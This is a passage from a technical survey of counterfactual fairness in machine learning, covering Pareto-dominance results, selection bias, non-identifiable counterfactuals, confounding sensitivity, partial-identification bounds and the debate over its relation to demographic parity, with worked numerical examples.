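An increase in prediction error matters because it affects the decisions that follow. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) consider a college with a limited number of places. Its decision makers all want more students to graduate. They differ in how much they value admitting more students from an underrepresented group, but none opposes it. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy, with the same number of places, that they all prefer.

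Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that policies satisfying counterfactual fairness, or one of several related causal requirements, are almost always dominated in this way. "Almost always" is a technical term here, meaning that the exceptions form a negligible set among the probability distributions the theorem covers.

Their simulation has 100,000 hypothetical applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect college preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and the test score. The best policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness is a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance of admission. Other policies would produce both more graduates and a more diverse class.

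To see why, suppose the highest chance of admission under any given fair policy is 0.9. Had an applicant with that chance belonged to the other race, they might have had various test scores, and fairness requires their average chance across those scores to be 0.9 as well. Since nobody's chance is above 0.9, every one of those scores must give a chance of exactly 0.9. If every score was possible, everybody in the other group must have a chance of 0.9. Each remaining applicant in the first group must then have a chance of 0.9 too, because fairness requires it to equal their average chance in the other group. Everyone therefore has the same chance, which is determined by the number of places.

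If the college also knew each applicant's age, and race had no effect on age, a counterfactually fair policy could use age but still couldn't use the test score. Nilforoshan and colleagues regard this as an unintended result of the mathematics.

The lottery result depends on uncertainty about the counterfactual score. If race instead changes everyone's score by the same number of points, c, each applicant has exactly one counterfactual score, and a policy that sets the two groups' cut-offs c points apart is fair. The general theorem does not cover this case either, because it requires the actual and counterfactual values to vary more freely. The Level 3 law school model assumes this constant shift, and Zhou and colleagues also assume that each record has a single counterfactual.

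Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare, since race probably affects different people's scores differently. They are likely right, which is a problem for the methods as well as the definition. Assuming the same shift for everyone makes useful fair predictions possible, but only by ignoring differences in how much individuals have lost. A Level 2 model allows for these differences, but its averages can then violate the definition, as they did for the applicant who passed the exam.

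Silva would separate predictions from decisions. A school can predict each applicant's first-year grade fairly, then weigh those predictions with other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background. Silva adds that anyone who expects counterfactual fairness alone to deliver Pareto optimality has misunderstood it. This answers the objection that the definition is a bad admissions policy, since it was never meant to be a complete one. But the fairness guarantee applies to the prediction and may not hold for the final decision, which is what the applicant cares about.

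The theorem also assumes that decision makers care only about the number of graduates and diversity. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for an applicant's chances to depend on race might prefer the lottery, even with fewer graduates and less diversity.

### When the fair predictor is the most accurate

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, question whether fairness has to reduce accuracy. They point out that researchers usually measure accuracy on data like the training data, which may be biased. In practice, the relevant measure may be accuracy in a population without that bias.

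Suppose a disease affects half of all rich people and half of all poor people. A clinic's records include every healthy rich person but only half of the ill ones, and every ill poor person but only half of the healthy ones. In the records, a third of the rich and two thirds of the poor have the disease. A model that uses wealth will be more accurate on the records than one that gives everyone a 50% risk. In the whole population, however, 50% is the correct risk for both groups, so the model that uses wealth is wrong about both.

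Anthis and Veitch prove a general version of this. Among counterfactually fair predictors, take the one with the lowest error on the biased data. It also has the lowest error of all predictors, fair or unfair, in the population without selection, if either of these conditions holds:

- The link between A and Y arises because both affect who enters the data, and the overall frequency of Y is the same in the data as in the population.
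- The link arises because A and the predictors X affect who enters the data.

The clinic satisfies the first condition, since half of the people in its records are ill, just as in the population. As an example of the second, Anthis and Veitch describe a bank that has repayment data only for people who chose to deal with it, a choice that depends on their finances and their group. (They also use causal structure to connect counterfactual fairness with group measures.)

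The theorem assumes that A has no real effect on Y, so it doesn't cover cases where discrimination actually makes people less likely to graduate or to repay a loan. It also assumes there is no measurement error, where the recorded outcome differs from the true one, because a predictor trained on wrong outcomes may not be best at predicting the true ones. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the law school case if professors mark one group more harshly.

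So the theorem is consistent with the results of Nilforoshan and colleagues. In their simulated college, race affects preparation and, through it, graduation. In the clinic, wealth appears to affect disease only because of how people came to be in the records. The formula from Zhou and colleagues fits both cases, since it implies that fairness reduces accuracy if A affects Y once U is fixed, and not otherwise.

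### A favourable prediction in an unfair world

If A affects Y, a fair predictor makes systematic errors. In the High Crime example, the fair prediction 2U + 1 is 1 too low for everyone with A = 1 and 1 too high for everyone with A = 0. If Y were a good outcome, such as success in business, the A = 0 group would be disadvantaged, and the predictor would overestimate how well each of its members will do.

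Silva considers this a better objection to counterfactual fairness than the technical ones. A student who faces the same obstacles at law school as before it may fail there, losing time and money, when a less demanding course would have offered a better chance of success. A business owner whose customers are prejudiced may default on a loan that a fair prediction helped to secure. A reviewer of the original paper similarly asked what would happen if banks lent fairly to women but customers kept avoiding businesses owned by women. Kusner and colleagues answered that a predictor cannot directly change customers' behaviour, but that fairer lending could increase the number of successful businesses owned by women, which might gradually weaken the prejudice.

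Silva replies that a higher risk of failure does not make failure certain, and that institutions should share the burden when it happens. Governments or charities could cover part of the loss on a loan, tax incentives could encourage banks to lend, and universities could make it easy for struggling students to transfer. In the meantime, a lender could screen out extreme cases using an ordinary prediction, then rank the remaining applicants by their fair scores.

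The proposals for sharing risk address the objection, but they depend on governments and universities, not on the predictor. The screening step brings back part of the original problem because it uses an ordinary prediction, which includes the effect of discrimination. Some applicants who fail the screening would have passed if they had belonged to another group.

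## Which causal assumptions does it need, and what if they are wrong?

Every guarantee so far holds only if the causal model is right. A predictor that is fair according to a school's model of its applicants may still treat the real applicants unfairly. The usual methods rely on four assumptions:

- The causal graph is correct, so the modeller knows which variables A affects.
- The equations have the right form. X = A + U, for example, means that changing A shifts everyone's score by the same amount.
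- No unmeasured factor influences both A and the other variables.
- Whether somebody appears in the data does not depend on A or on anything A affects.

Informed people can disagree about the causal graph. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) describes a university that wants to predict which students will graduate on time. Race may affect whether a student needs a job, and a job leaves less time for study. But race might also affect study time in other ways, and a job might hurt a student's chances of graduating on time even if it doesn't reduce study time. A strict meritocrat might say that hours of study should keep their actual value in the counterfactual world, whatever caused them. Each view gives a different model and, in general, a different fair predictor.

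An unmeasured common cause can make a correction for unfairness backfire. Suppose a score is X = A + U, and historical conditions influenced both which group people belong to and whether they grew up near good schools. People with A = 1 more often did, so their U is 1 higher on average and the groups' average scores differ by 2. A modeller who attributes the whole gap to A will use X − 2A as the fair score. An applicant with A = 1 and X = 3 then gets 1, but would have got 2 with A = 0.

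### Two worlds that no experiment can tell apart

If anyone could run an experiment that assigned A at random, it would remove common causes of A and the other variables, but it would not determine the equations. Let A and U be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1, and suppose nobody can observe U.

- World 1: X = U.
- World 2: X = U when A = 0, and X = 1 − U when A = 1.

In both worlds, half of each group has X = 1. If an experimenter sets everyone's A to 0 or sets everyone's A to 1, half the people still have X = 1. Setting X never changes A. Every observation and every experiment on A and X therefore gives the same results in both worlds.

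The predictor Ŷ = X is nonetheless counterfactually fair in World 1, where A has no effect on X, but in World 2 changing A would reverse the prediction for every person. For example, someone in World 2 with A = 0 and X = 1 has U = 1, and would have had X = 0 if A had been 1. A quantity is called non-identifiable when, as here, models that fit all the available data equally well give different values for it.

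Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations and experiments. They therefore regard whatever remains after testing as conjecture, open to revision if somebody later measures a hidden variable. Measuring U would distinguish the two worlds, because X always equals U in World 1 but only half the time in World 2.

The example does not depend on the coins being fair. Suppose that in a randomised experiment, X = 1 for 60% of people with A = 0 and 40% of people with A = 1. Changing A must then change X for at least 20% of people, but it could change X for everyone.

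Silva makes a similar point about the equation X = A + U, which uses the same U whatever value A takes. Each person might instead have one error term for A = 0 and another for A = 1. If both terms have the same distribution, no experiment can distinguish the two models, but the choice between them matters for fairness. With a shared error term, the applicant with A = 1 and X = 3 would certainly have scored 2 if A had been 0. With separate terms, the applicant might have scored much more or less. Silva uses this difference to show that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness.

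### Fairness in several models at once

If experts disagree about the model, a school could ask for a predictor that is fair under all of their models. Taken literally, this requirement can rule out every useful predictor. If the prediction is f(x, a), fairness in World 1 requires f(x, 0) = f(x, 1), and fairness in World 2 requires f(x, 0) = f(1 − x, 1). Together these equations make f the same for all four combinations of x and a, so everyone gets the same prediction. Russell and colleagues argue that predictions generally become constant in this way as the number of models grows. If the counterfactuals are uncertain, even two models may be enough.

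They therefore relax the requirement. A predictor satisfies (ε, δ)-approximate counterfactual fairness if, for every record and every alternative value a′,

P(|f(X_A←a, a) − f(X_A←a′, a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ.

A predicted grade may thus differ between the two worlds by more than ε only with probability at most δ. Setting both numbers to zero gives the stricter version of the definition. If the model determines each counterfactual exactly, only ε matters.

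Training works as follows:

1. Fit each candidate model to the data and use it to generate counterfactual records for everyone.
2. Train a predictor to minimise its ordinary error plus λ times a penalty. For each person and each model, the penalty is the amount by which the gap between the actual and counterfactual predictions exceeds ε.
3. Try different values of λ and keep the smallest one that satisfies the requirement.

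The finished predictor uses ordinary records, so nobody has to infer U for a new applicant. Russell and colleagues also considered averaging the fair predictors, weighted by the probability of each model. They rejected this because the average could be unfair under every model, and because a regulator may want to limit the worst case.

They tested the method on the law school data, with the Level 2 and Level 3 models as candidates. Test error rose as they lowered ε. On the COMPAS data, they used two models with different arrows to predict reoffending. With small δ, their predictors were clearly more accurate than a constant prediction, and approached the accuracy of an unfair predictor as ε increased.

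These tests were more lenient than the definition, which applies to everyone. Russell and colleagues accepted a predictor if it met the requirement for 95% of individuals. Some of their COMPAS results also use δ = 0.5, which allows a person's two predictions to differ by more than ε half the time. The method protects only under the models on the list, and someone has to specify each of them in full. A school that lists World 1 but not World 2 gets no protection if World 2 is the true one.

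### How much hidden confounding would it take?

Confounding means that an unmeasured common cause affects two variables. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) measures how quickly fairness breaks down as confounding increases. In the paper's law school model, race affects college grades and the exam score, and grades also affect the exam score. As in a Level 3 model, each variable has an error term. The school's guessed model treats the error terms as independent, whereas the model assumed to be true allows a correlation p between them.

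1. Fit the guessed model and train a fair predictor on its error terms.
2. Choose p, fit the confounded model, and use it to generate each student's counterfactual grades and exam score.
3. Give these to the predictor, calculating the error terms with the guessed model, since that is the one the school uses.
4. Average the squared difference between each student's actual and counterfactual predictions.

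If the guessed model is right, the result is zero. With more than two variables, one can search for the most damaging set of correlations below a chosen limit. One can also find the correlation at which unfairness becomes unacceptable, then ask experts whether that much confounding is plausible.

On the law school data, unfairness rose as soon as p moved above zero, increased only slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose faster. The second test used a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service to predict health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation, with race as the protected attribute. The curve had a similar shape. In both tests, the fair predictor scored better at every level of confounding than two ordinary predictors, one with access to A and one without.

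That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary predictors differently. They took the squared difference between an ordinary predictor's output and the fair predictor's output on the same real record. An ordinary predictor can do badly on this measure just because it predicts biased grades more accurately.

Also, the kind of confounding they studied may do little harm in these models. In a linear version, grades are G = A + e₁ and the exam score is L = G + e₂, where both error terms have variance 1 and their correlation is p. A regression of L on A and G wrongly attributes part of e₂ to G and leaves the residual e₂ − pe₁. This residual differs from the true error term e₂, but it doesn't depend on A, so a predictor that uses it is still fair. The unfairness in the experiments may therefore come mostly from imperfect fitting. Kilbertus and colleagues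 suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the initial rise and that numerical instability caused the final one. Confounding that involves A, as in the example of people who grew up near good schools, is more dangerous, but these experiments do not include it.

### Bounds on what the data leave open

Data may limit an answer to a range even when they cannot determine it. In *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) assume a known graph, discrete variables and independent background variables, but make no assumption about the form of the equations. They show that the counterfactual prediction is non-identifiable if and only if the evidence about a person includes something that A affects and that affects the prediction. An exam score in an applicant's file is a typical example, so most informative predictors will have this problem.

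We cannot tell from the data what score the applicant would have had in the other group. Wu and colleagues calculate the upper bound using whichever score gives the highest chance of a favourable prediction, and the lower bound using whichever gives the lowest. In the two-worlds example with Ŷ = X, the range is correctly 0 to 1, because Worlds 1 and 2 are at opposite ends of it.

The bounds can be wider than necessary. In the 60% and 40% example, someone with A = 0 and X = 1 again gets a range of 0 to 1. The true upper limit is two thirds, because only 40% of people have X = 1 when A is 1, so at most two thirds of the 60% can keep X = 1 after the change.

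Wu and colleagues checked the bounds on 100,000 synthetic records, for which they knew the true equations. The table shows, for four types of people, how much a change of group would alter their chance of a favourable decision.

| Type of person | Lower bound | True effect | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.328 | 0.399 |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.467 | 0.471 |
| 3 | −0.082 | −0.038 | 0.147 |
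| 4 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.374 |

If we tolerate effects of up to 0.05 in either direction, the decisions are certainly unfair to types 1, 2 and 4. The bounds are inconclusive for type 3, although the true effect is within this limit.

Wu and colleagues also use the bounds to repair a classifier. They change some of its decisions at random, using linear programming to choose probabilities that keep the bounds within the tolerance and lose as little accuracy as possible. On the synthetic data, a repaired logistic regression was 62.5% accurate, compared with 56.6% for a predictor that used only non-descendants of A. A Level 3 predictor was unfair to two of the four types. Every observed variable in these data has only two values, and an equation with an additive error term describes such variables poorly.

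The repair reduced accuracy more on Adult, a US census dataset used to predict income. Logistic regression fell from 77.2% to 69.5%, while the predictor without descendants reached 66.9%. A follow-up, *PC-Fairness* (2019), extends the approach to path-specific fairness. Silva recommends it as an early example of a direction worth pursuing.

More recent work also drops the assumption of a known graph. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) use an algorithm to find every causal graph compatible with the data, then discard those that conflict with what is already known. For each remaining graph, they repeatedly draw equations and a distribution of U that fit the data, and calculate the fairness measure each time. The pooled results give an interval for the measure. The method works for any categorical data and doesn't require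 linear equations.

One analysis of the COMPAS data separated the direct effect of a protected attribute on the risk score from its indirect effect, for example through prior criminal records, and from a spurious effect due to common causes such as birthplace. Being older had a negative direct effect on the score. The spurious effect was positive for African-American defendants compared with everyone else. A spurious effect does not by itself violate counterfactual fairness, because race does not cause it.

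This method still makes two assumptions. When the data don't determine the answer, the interval depends partly on how the sampler draws its models, so a 95% interval can omit possibilities that fit the data perfectly. Rho and colleagues guarantee the true bounds only for the full range of draws, and only as the amount of data grows. Algorithms that learn graphs also usually assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only if the graph implies it, never because causal effects happen to cancel out. In the two-worlds example, A and X are independent in both worlds, so such an algorithm would draw no arrow between them and choose World 1 even if World 2 were true.

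### Who gets into the data

Fawkes and colleagues object that the usual models treat A as if it were assigned at random. If U is independent of A, the men who applied to law school, had they been born female, would as a group have had the same grades and scores as the women who actually applied. This property, called ignorability, is doubtful if society steers women away from law, because some of those men would never have taken the entrance exam as women. In the 1950s, many of them would probably not have gone to college at all, so there would be no college grades for a model to recompute.

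Sex at birth is close to random, so ignorability may roughly hold across a whole population, but it can still fail among applicants. Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of this analysis because it is correlated from birth with family circumstances. They give the example of an applicant with a disability that halves the time available for study. Anyone who reaches law school despite this is probably exceptional, but the usual model would treat them like an average applicant without the disability.

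An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Let A = 1 mean that a person has the disability, let U be equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6 in both groups, and let the score be X = U − 2A. Only people who score at least 3 apply. Applicants without the disability have U from 3 to 6, so their average score is 4.5. Applicants with the disability have U equal to 5 or 6, so they score 3 or 4, and their average is 3.5.

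A modeller who sees only applicants will conclude that the disability lowers scores by 1 point, when it actually lowers them by 2. Adding 1 point to the disabled applicants' scores raises their average to 4.5, the same as everyone else's, but without the disability they would have averaged 5.5.

Silva replies that counterfactual fairness does reward this applicant, citing the earlier comparison of two candidates with the same college grades. In the example, even the wrong model ranks such a pair correctly, because it credits a disabled applicant who scored 4 with 5, ahead of anyone else who scored 4. But the right model would credit this applicant with 6, level with the best applicants without the disability. Silva compares people with the same grades, while Fawkes and colleagues compare the disabled applicant with applicants in general. The definition can give this applicant full credit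 only if the model accounts for the people who never applied.

Silva accepts that selection matters and thinks Fawkes and colleagues could have gone further. The way people enter the data often changes between training a predictor and using it, which can make its predictions worse even when fairness is not at issue.

Fawkes and colleagues say that anyone who uses a model with independent background variables should be able to defend one of three claims:

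- The data cover the whole population, as a census does.
- People enter the data in a way that does not depend on A or the other variables, as in a random sample.
- Selection does depend on them, but its effects cancel exactly. Each person's chance of being in the data, divided by the average chance in their group, would have to be the same if they had belonged to the other group.

Law school applicants are neither the whole population nor a random sample of it, and there is no obvious reason to expect exact cancellation.

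For some datasets, cancellation provably fails. Women are a little under half as likely as men to appear in the Adult data. The dataset includes everyone in the census records who meets certain conditions, such as having worked and earned more than $100 in the year, so a woman who meets them is certain to be included. For the effects to cancel, the same person born male would need a chance of inclusion above 200%, which is impossible. Therefore, no model with independent background variables can give the right counterfactuals for sex in these data, although researchers have used such models to test path-specific methods on them. This check can rule a model out, but passing it is no evidence that the model is right.

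One could try to defend these models by interpreting their counterfactuals differently. They might describe only people who would have applied in either world, but nobody can tell who those people are. Or they might describe a person whose sex changes at the moment of application. The college grades and exam score would already exist by then, so the right test would change only A. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that when ignorability fails, a predictor that is fair according to such a model guarantees only demographic parity among the people in the data.

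## How does it differ from demographic parity and other group measures?

Demographic parity compares the rates of favourable predictions in two groups, and these rates can be equal even when individual predictions depend on A. In the earlier example with odd and even birthdays, half of each group gets a favourable prediction, yet changing A would flip every person's prediction. Kusner and colleagues therefore reject any requirement that constrains only an average effect.

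*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more ordinary example. Some women who apply to a university have faced more educational barriers than others. The university can achieve demographic parity by admitting enough women who faced few barriers, without helping those who faced more.

Fawkes and Evans calculate what share of individual decisions could depend on group membership when two groups have the same acceptance rate. Suppose a school admits 30% of men and 30% of women, and any link between sex and the other factors in its decision comes from the effects of sex. Some applicants might get in only if they were men, and others only if they were women. These two sets must be the same size, or the admission rates would differ, but each could be anything from 0% to 30% of all applicants. Sex could therefore decide the outcome for anywhere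 from 0% to 60% of applicants.

### The claim that they are equivalent

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, nonetheless argue that the two notions amount to the same thing. They prove one theorem in each direction, both assuming that the background variables U are independent of A. They defend this assumption partly on moral grounds, arguing that U is supposed to represent what a person can control, which should not depend on race or sex.

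The proof that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity has three steps:

1. For each record x in group a, fairness makes the distribution of predictions the same whether we set A to a or to a′.
2. Average over all the records in group a. The actual predictions for these people have the same distribution as the predictions they would have received in group a′.
3. U has the same distribution in both groups. The people from group a, if moved to a′, would therefore receive the same distribution of predictions as the people already there. So the two groups' actual predictions have the same distribution.

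For the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter show that anyone can modify a predictor that satisfies parity into one that is counterfactually fair:

1. Take a predictor f(x, a) that satisfies parity, and call its output u.
2. Parity makes u independent of A, so treat u as the estimate of a background variable.
3. Define a new predictor that simply returns u. Changing A does not change a background variable, so the prediction stays the same.

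The new predictor gives everyone the same prediction as the old one. If this made predictions fair to real people, every predictor that satisfies parity would already be fair. But calling f(x, a) a background variable doesn't stop A from affecting it. In World 2 of the two-worlds example, the predictor Ŷ = X satisfies parity, although changing A would reverse everyone's prediction. Silva identifies the proof's error as confusing a mathematical construct with a real cause.

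Rosenblatt and Witter say that they are free to choose the causal model, and that parity does not guarantee fairness once somebody else has specified one. On that reading, their theorem is true but weak. If nothing confounds A, one can always construct a model that fits the data and makes a given parity predictor fair. One such model treats the prediction as a background variable and generates X from the prediction, A and additional noise. Silva points out that an adversary can choose a different model that fits the same data but makes the predictor unfair.

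### Silva's counterexample

In a simple model, each applicant has two potential scores, X₀ if A = 0 and X₁ if A = 1. The scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. A is independent of both, as if a coin toss had assigned it. We observe X₀ for applicants with A = 0 and X₁ for applicants with A = 1.

Silva's predictor subtracts the group's mean from the score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Here that leaves the score unchanged, so Ŷ = X. Predictions follow the same normal distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds exactly.

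Now take an applicant with A = 0 and X = 2, whose prediction is 2. Given X₀ = x, the other score X₁ is normal with mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². If ρ = 0.5, this applicant's counterfactual prediction has mean 1 and variance 0.75. The chance that it would have been 2 or more is only about 12%. (Silva sets both means to 1, but the formula for the mean is then wrong. It is right for means of 0.)

By the same calculation, with ρ = 0.5, people who score above average would on average have scored lower in the other group, and people who score below average would have scored higher. Each group therefore contains as many people who gain from their membership as people who lose from it, which cannot be detected from the group rates. The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1, and ρ cannot be determined from any data because nobody has a score in both groups.

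Demographic parity can lead to counterfactual fairness under stronger assumptions. Suppose X = A + U, with the same U whatever value A takes, and U independent of A. A linear rule pA + qX then equals (p + q)A + qU. This is independent of A only if p + q = 0, which leaves qU, a fair predictor. Silva comments that this result depends on the equation for X, which already assumes that the two potential scores are perfectly correlated.

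### Fair predictors that violate parity

Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest setting, where the background variables are independent of A and the predictor uses only those variables. In the earlier example of people who grew up near good schools, U is 1 higher on average for people with A = 1. The predictor Ŷ = U is counterfactually fair, but its average differs by 1 between the groups.

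Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness differ further from demographic parity, as the 1973 graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley illustrate. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. But the original investigators found no significant difference within departments. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

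The usual causal model of the Berkeley admissions data lets sex affect both the choice of department and the decision, with no hidden common causes. Bhadane and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in this model, so the gap of almost ten points in admission rates is evidence against counterfactual fairness. A path-specific version that permits the effect through choice of department requires only equal admission rates within each department, which the data do not contradict. Someone who thinks Berkeley treated women fairly therefore needs the path-specific version, for which parity is the wrong test.

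Generali Lince and colleagues prove that, in their model, which redraws a student's noise in the counterfactual world, counterfactual fairness is the same as demographic parity among students with equal underlying ability. If ability has the same distribution in both groups, parity across the whole population follows, but population-wide parity doesn't guarantee parity at each level of ability. The modeller still needs causal assumptions to infer each student's ability from the record.

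### The law school experiment

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six predictors on the law school data. Two of them start from the predictions of an ordinary linear model, which uses race, sex, college grades and the entrance exam, and rescale them within each group. One converts each student's prediction ȳ to

ŷ = μ + σ(ȳ − μₐ)/σₐ,

where μₐ and σₐ are the mean and standard deviation in the student's group, and μ and σ are those of all students. The other finds the student's percentile within the group and assigns the prediction at that percentile among all students.

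To test parity, they ranked students by predicted grade and used a Kruskal–Wallis test to compare the ranks across four groups defined by race and sex. A small p-value means that differences this large would be unlikely if the groups had the same distribution.

| Predictor | p-value for parity | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full linear model | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ | 0.881 |
| Grades and exam only | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.933 |
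| Latent knowledge (Level 2) | 0.951 | 0.936 |
| Error terms (Level 3) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.908 |
| Rescaled by mean and spread | 0.983 | 0.919 |
| Rescaled by percentile | 0.998 | 0.921 |

The latent-knowledge predictor passes the test, and the error-term predictor fails it badly. Both rescaled predictors pass with lower error than the latent-knowledge predictor, and they need no causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the simple methods are better. (The test mainly detects differences in typical rank, so passing it does not prove that the distributions are identical.)

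The lower error is not strong evidence for rescaling, which only has to satisfy demographic parity. In the setting where counterfactual fairness implies parity, the most accurate predictor that satisfies parity must be at least as accurate as the most accurate counterfactually fair one. Rescaling would also be counterfactually fair if every student kept the same percentile after a change of group, but that is a causal assumption, equivalent to ρ = 1 in Silva's example.

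Silva has several objections to the experiment. Rosenblatt and Witter label the predictor that uses grades and exam scores "Level 1", but the original Level 1 excludes anything that A affects. Their predictor is just fairness through unawareness. Silva also rejects the claim that the error-term predictor is counterfactually fair but violates demographic parity, because there is no reason to consider a predictor fair if it is built on a wrong causal model.

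This second objection seems right. The Level 3 model assumes that the error terms are independent of race and sex, which implies parity, and Kusner and colleagues pointed out in their appendix that data could refute this assumption. The error terms also failed the test, with p-values of 0.0126 for college grades and 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the exam. These results are therefore evidence against the additive model as Rosenblatt and Witter fitted it. It is less clear whether they also count against the original Level 3 predictor, since Silva could not work out exactly what Rosenblatt and Witter's version does.

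The other disagreement is about how predictors rank people within a group. Rosenblatt and Witter propose that a fair predictor should keep the same order within each group as an unfair one. Among 40 randomly chosen Black men, the rescaled predictions kept the order of the full linear model, while the predictors based on counterfactual fairness changed it. Silva answers that rescaling preserves order by construction, and that predictors using different information will disagree when the data are this noisy. Silva also found that the linear model's order agreed poorly with the order of the students' real first-year grades, so there is little reason to preserve it.

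The proof that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity still holds when U is independent of A and the predictor uses only U, so in that case a failed parity test rules out counterfactual fairness. The experiment also shows that rescaling is an easy way to get parity. The converse, that parity implies counterfactual fairness, doesn't hold up as a claim about real people, but it is still repeated. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats the equivalence as established and rejects counterfactual fairness partly for that reason.

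### Which group measure fits which bias

Anthis and Veitch also connect counterfactual fairness to group measures, but they specify the causal structure first, and the matching measure depends on it. They assume that nothing in the model causes A and that, once A is known, X is informative about Y only through the part of X that A does not affect. A fair predictor uses only that part. They prove that this part relates to A and Y in the data differently for each of three sources of bias. The invented numbers below show why.

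**Demographic parity can hold even when the outcome is measured with bias.** Suppose race affects whether the police record an offence, but not whether somebody commits one. Half of each group reoffends, and a predictor identifies these people perfectly from facts that race does not affect. It therefore flags half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. The bias affects only the recorded outcome, so the predictor's inputs are still distributed the same way across groups.

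The other measures fail because they use the recorded outcome. If the police record every offence in the first group but only half in the second, a third of the people without a record in the second group have a flag, compared with none in the first. The false positive rates therefore appear unequal, although the predictor made no mistakes. Calibration also fails, because everyone with a flag in the first group has a record, but only half of those with a flag in the second group do.

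**Selection on the label matches equalized odds.** In the clinic from the earlier example, a third of the rich patients in the records are ill, compared with two thirds of the poor ones, because wealth and illness both affect who gets into the records. Suppose the predictor is a blood test that is positive for 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, whatever their wealth. Selection changes the share of ill people in each group but not how ill people respond to the test, so the true and false positive rates remain equal across groups. Demographic parity fails because the test is positive for 33% of the rich patients and 57% of the poor ones. Calibration also fails because 80% of rich patients with a positive result are ill, compared with 94% of poor ones.

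**Selection on predictors matches calibration.** Suppose that in both groups, 90% of people with high savings repay a loan and 60% of people with low savings do. Half of each group has high savings. Everyone in the first group uses the bank, but half of those with low savings in the second group stay away. If the bank predicts repayment only for customers with high savings, 50% of customers in the first group and 67% in the second get a favourable prediction. Customers with the same savings repay at the same rate in both groups, so the predictions are calibrated. Equalized odds fails because the true positive rates are 60% and 75%.

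Anthis and Veitch thus offer a way to choose between these conflicting measures by finding out how the bias got into the data. In the clinic, a parity gap is not evidence of counterfactual unfairness, and closing it would mean treating the same blood test result differently for rich and poor patients.

They checked the results on the Adult income data, using a simulated protected attribute that they assigned to half the people and that affected the recorded race. They introduced each bias artificially, then measured the gaps between the groups for a counterfactually fair predictor.

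| Bias | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Selection on the label | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Selection on predictors | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In each row, only the matching gap is close to zero. This confirms the mathematics on data built to satisfy its assumptions, but cannot show which of the three biases a real dataset has.

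### Using a group measure as a test

Because group rates can be observed and counterfactuals cannot, these theorems could provide a practical test of counterfactual fairness. If the causal structure is right, a predictor that violates the matching group measure cannot be counterfactually fair. To conclude that a predictor satisfying the measure is counterfactually fair, Anthis and Veitch also assume faithfulness, meaning that causal effects never cancel exactly.

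Faithfulness is hardest to defend when somebody has trained the predictor to satisfy the group measure. Anthis and Veitch suggest using existing group fairness tools this way to enforce counterfactual fairness. But such training searches for a combination of inputs that removes the group difference, so an exact cancellation is no longer an unlikely coincidence. Rescaling within groups produces one deliberately. Fawkes and Evans give a similar warning based on a mathematical result that, among discrete causal models satisfying the required independences, those in which the prediction is also counterfactually fair form a negligible set. Satisfying a group measure is therefore better evidence of counterfactual fairness when nobody has adjusted the predictor to satisfy it.

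A classifier can violate a group measure and still be counterfactually fair if A is correlated with something it does not cause. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, tested this on photographs of celebrities. They used an image-editing model to change features associated with sex, such as facial hair and the jawline, and kept 230 edited photographs that human annotators judged acceptable. The classifiers predicted whether each person had blond hair.

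An ordinary classifier changed its answer for 10.26% of the edited pairs. Training it to give both versions of a photograph the same answer reduced this to 2.53%. On the original test photographs, however, the largest equalized-odds gap between the sexes grew from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points. When the task was to detect smiling in another set of photographs, changed answers fell from 18.06% to 9.20%, while the gap grew from 7.66 to 8.74 points.

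Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which is correlated with the edited characteristics but not caused by them. The edits don't change hair length, so a classifier can rely on it and still give both versions the same answer, while making different errors for men and women overall. Anthis and Veitch rule out such correlations by assuming that A has no causes in the model. An auditor who used equalized odds as a substitute for counterfactual fairness would have ranked the ordinary and retrained classifiers in the wrong order on both tasks.

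## What is changed when we imagine a person of another race or sex?

Counterfactual fairness forbids every effect of A on a prediction, however it comes about. The admissions gap at Berkeley, where women applied more often to competitive departments, shows why some people want to forbid only part of that effect.

Suppose an easy department admits 60% of its applicants and a hard one admits 20%, regardless of sex. Three quarters of the men apply to the easy department, and three quarters of the women apply to the hard one. The university then admits 50% of men and 30% of women. Sex affects admission through the choice of department, so the decisions violate counterfactual fairness even though neither department treats men and women differently.

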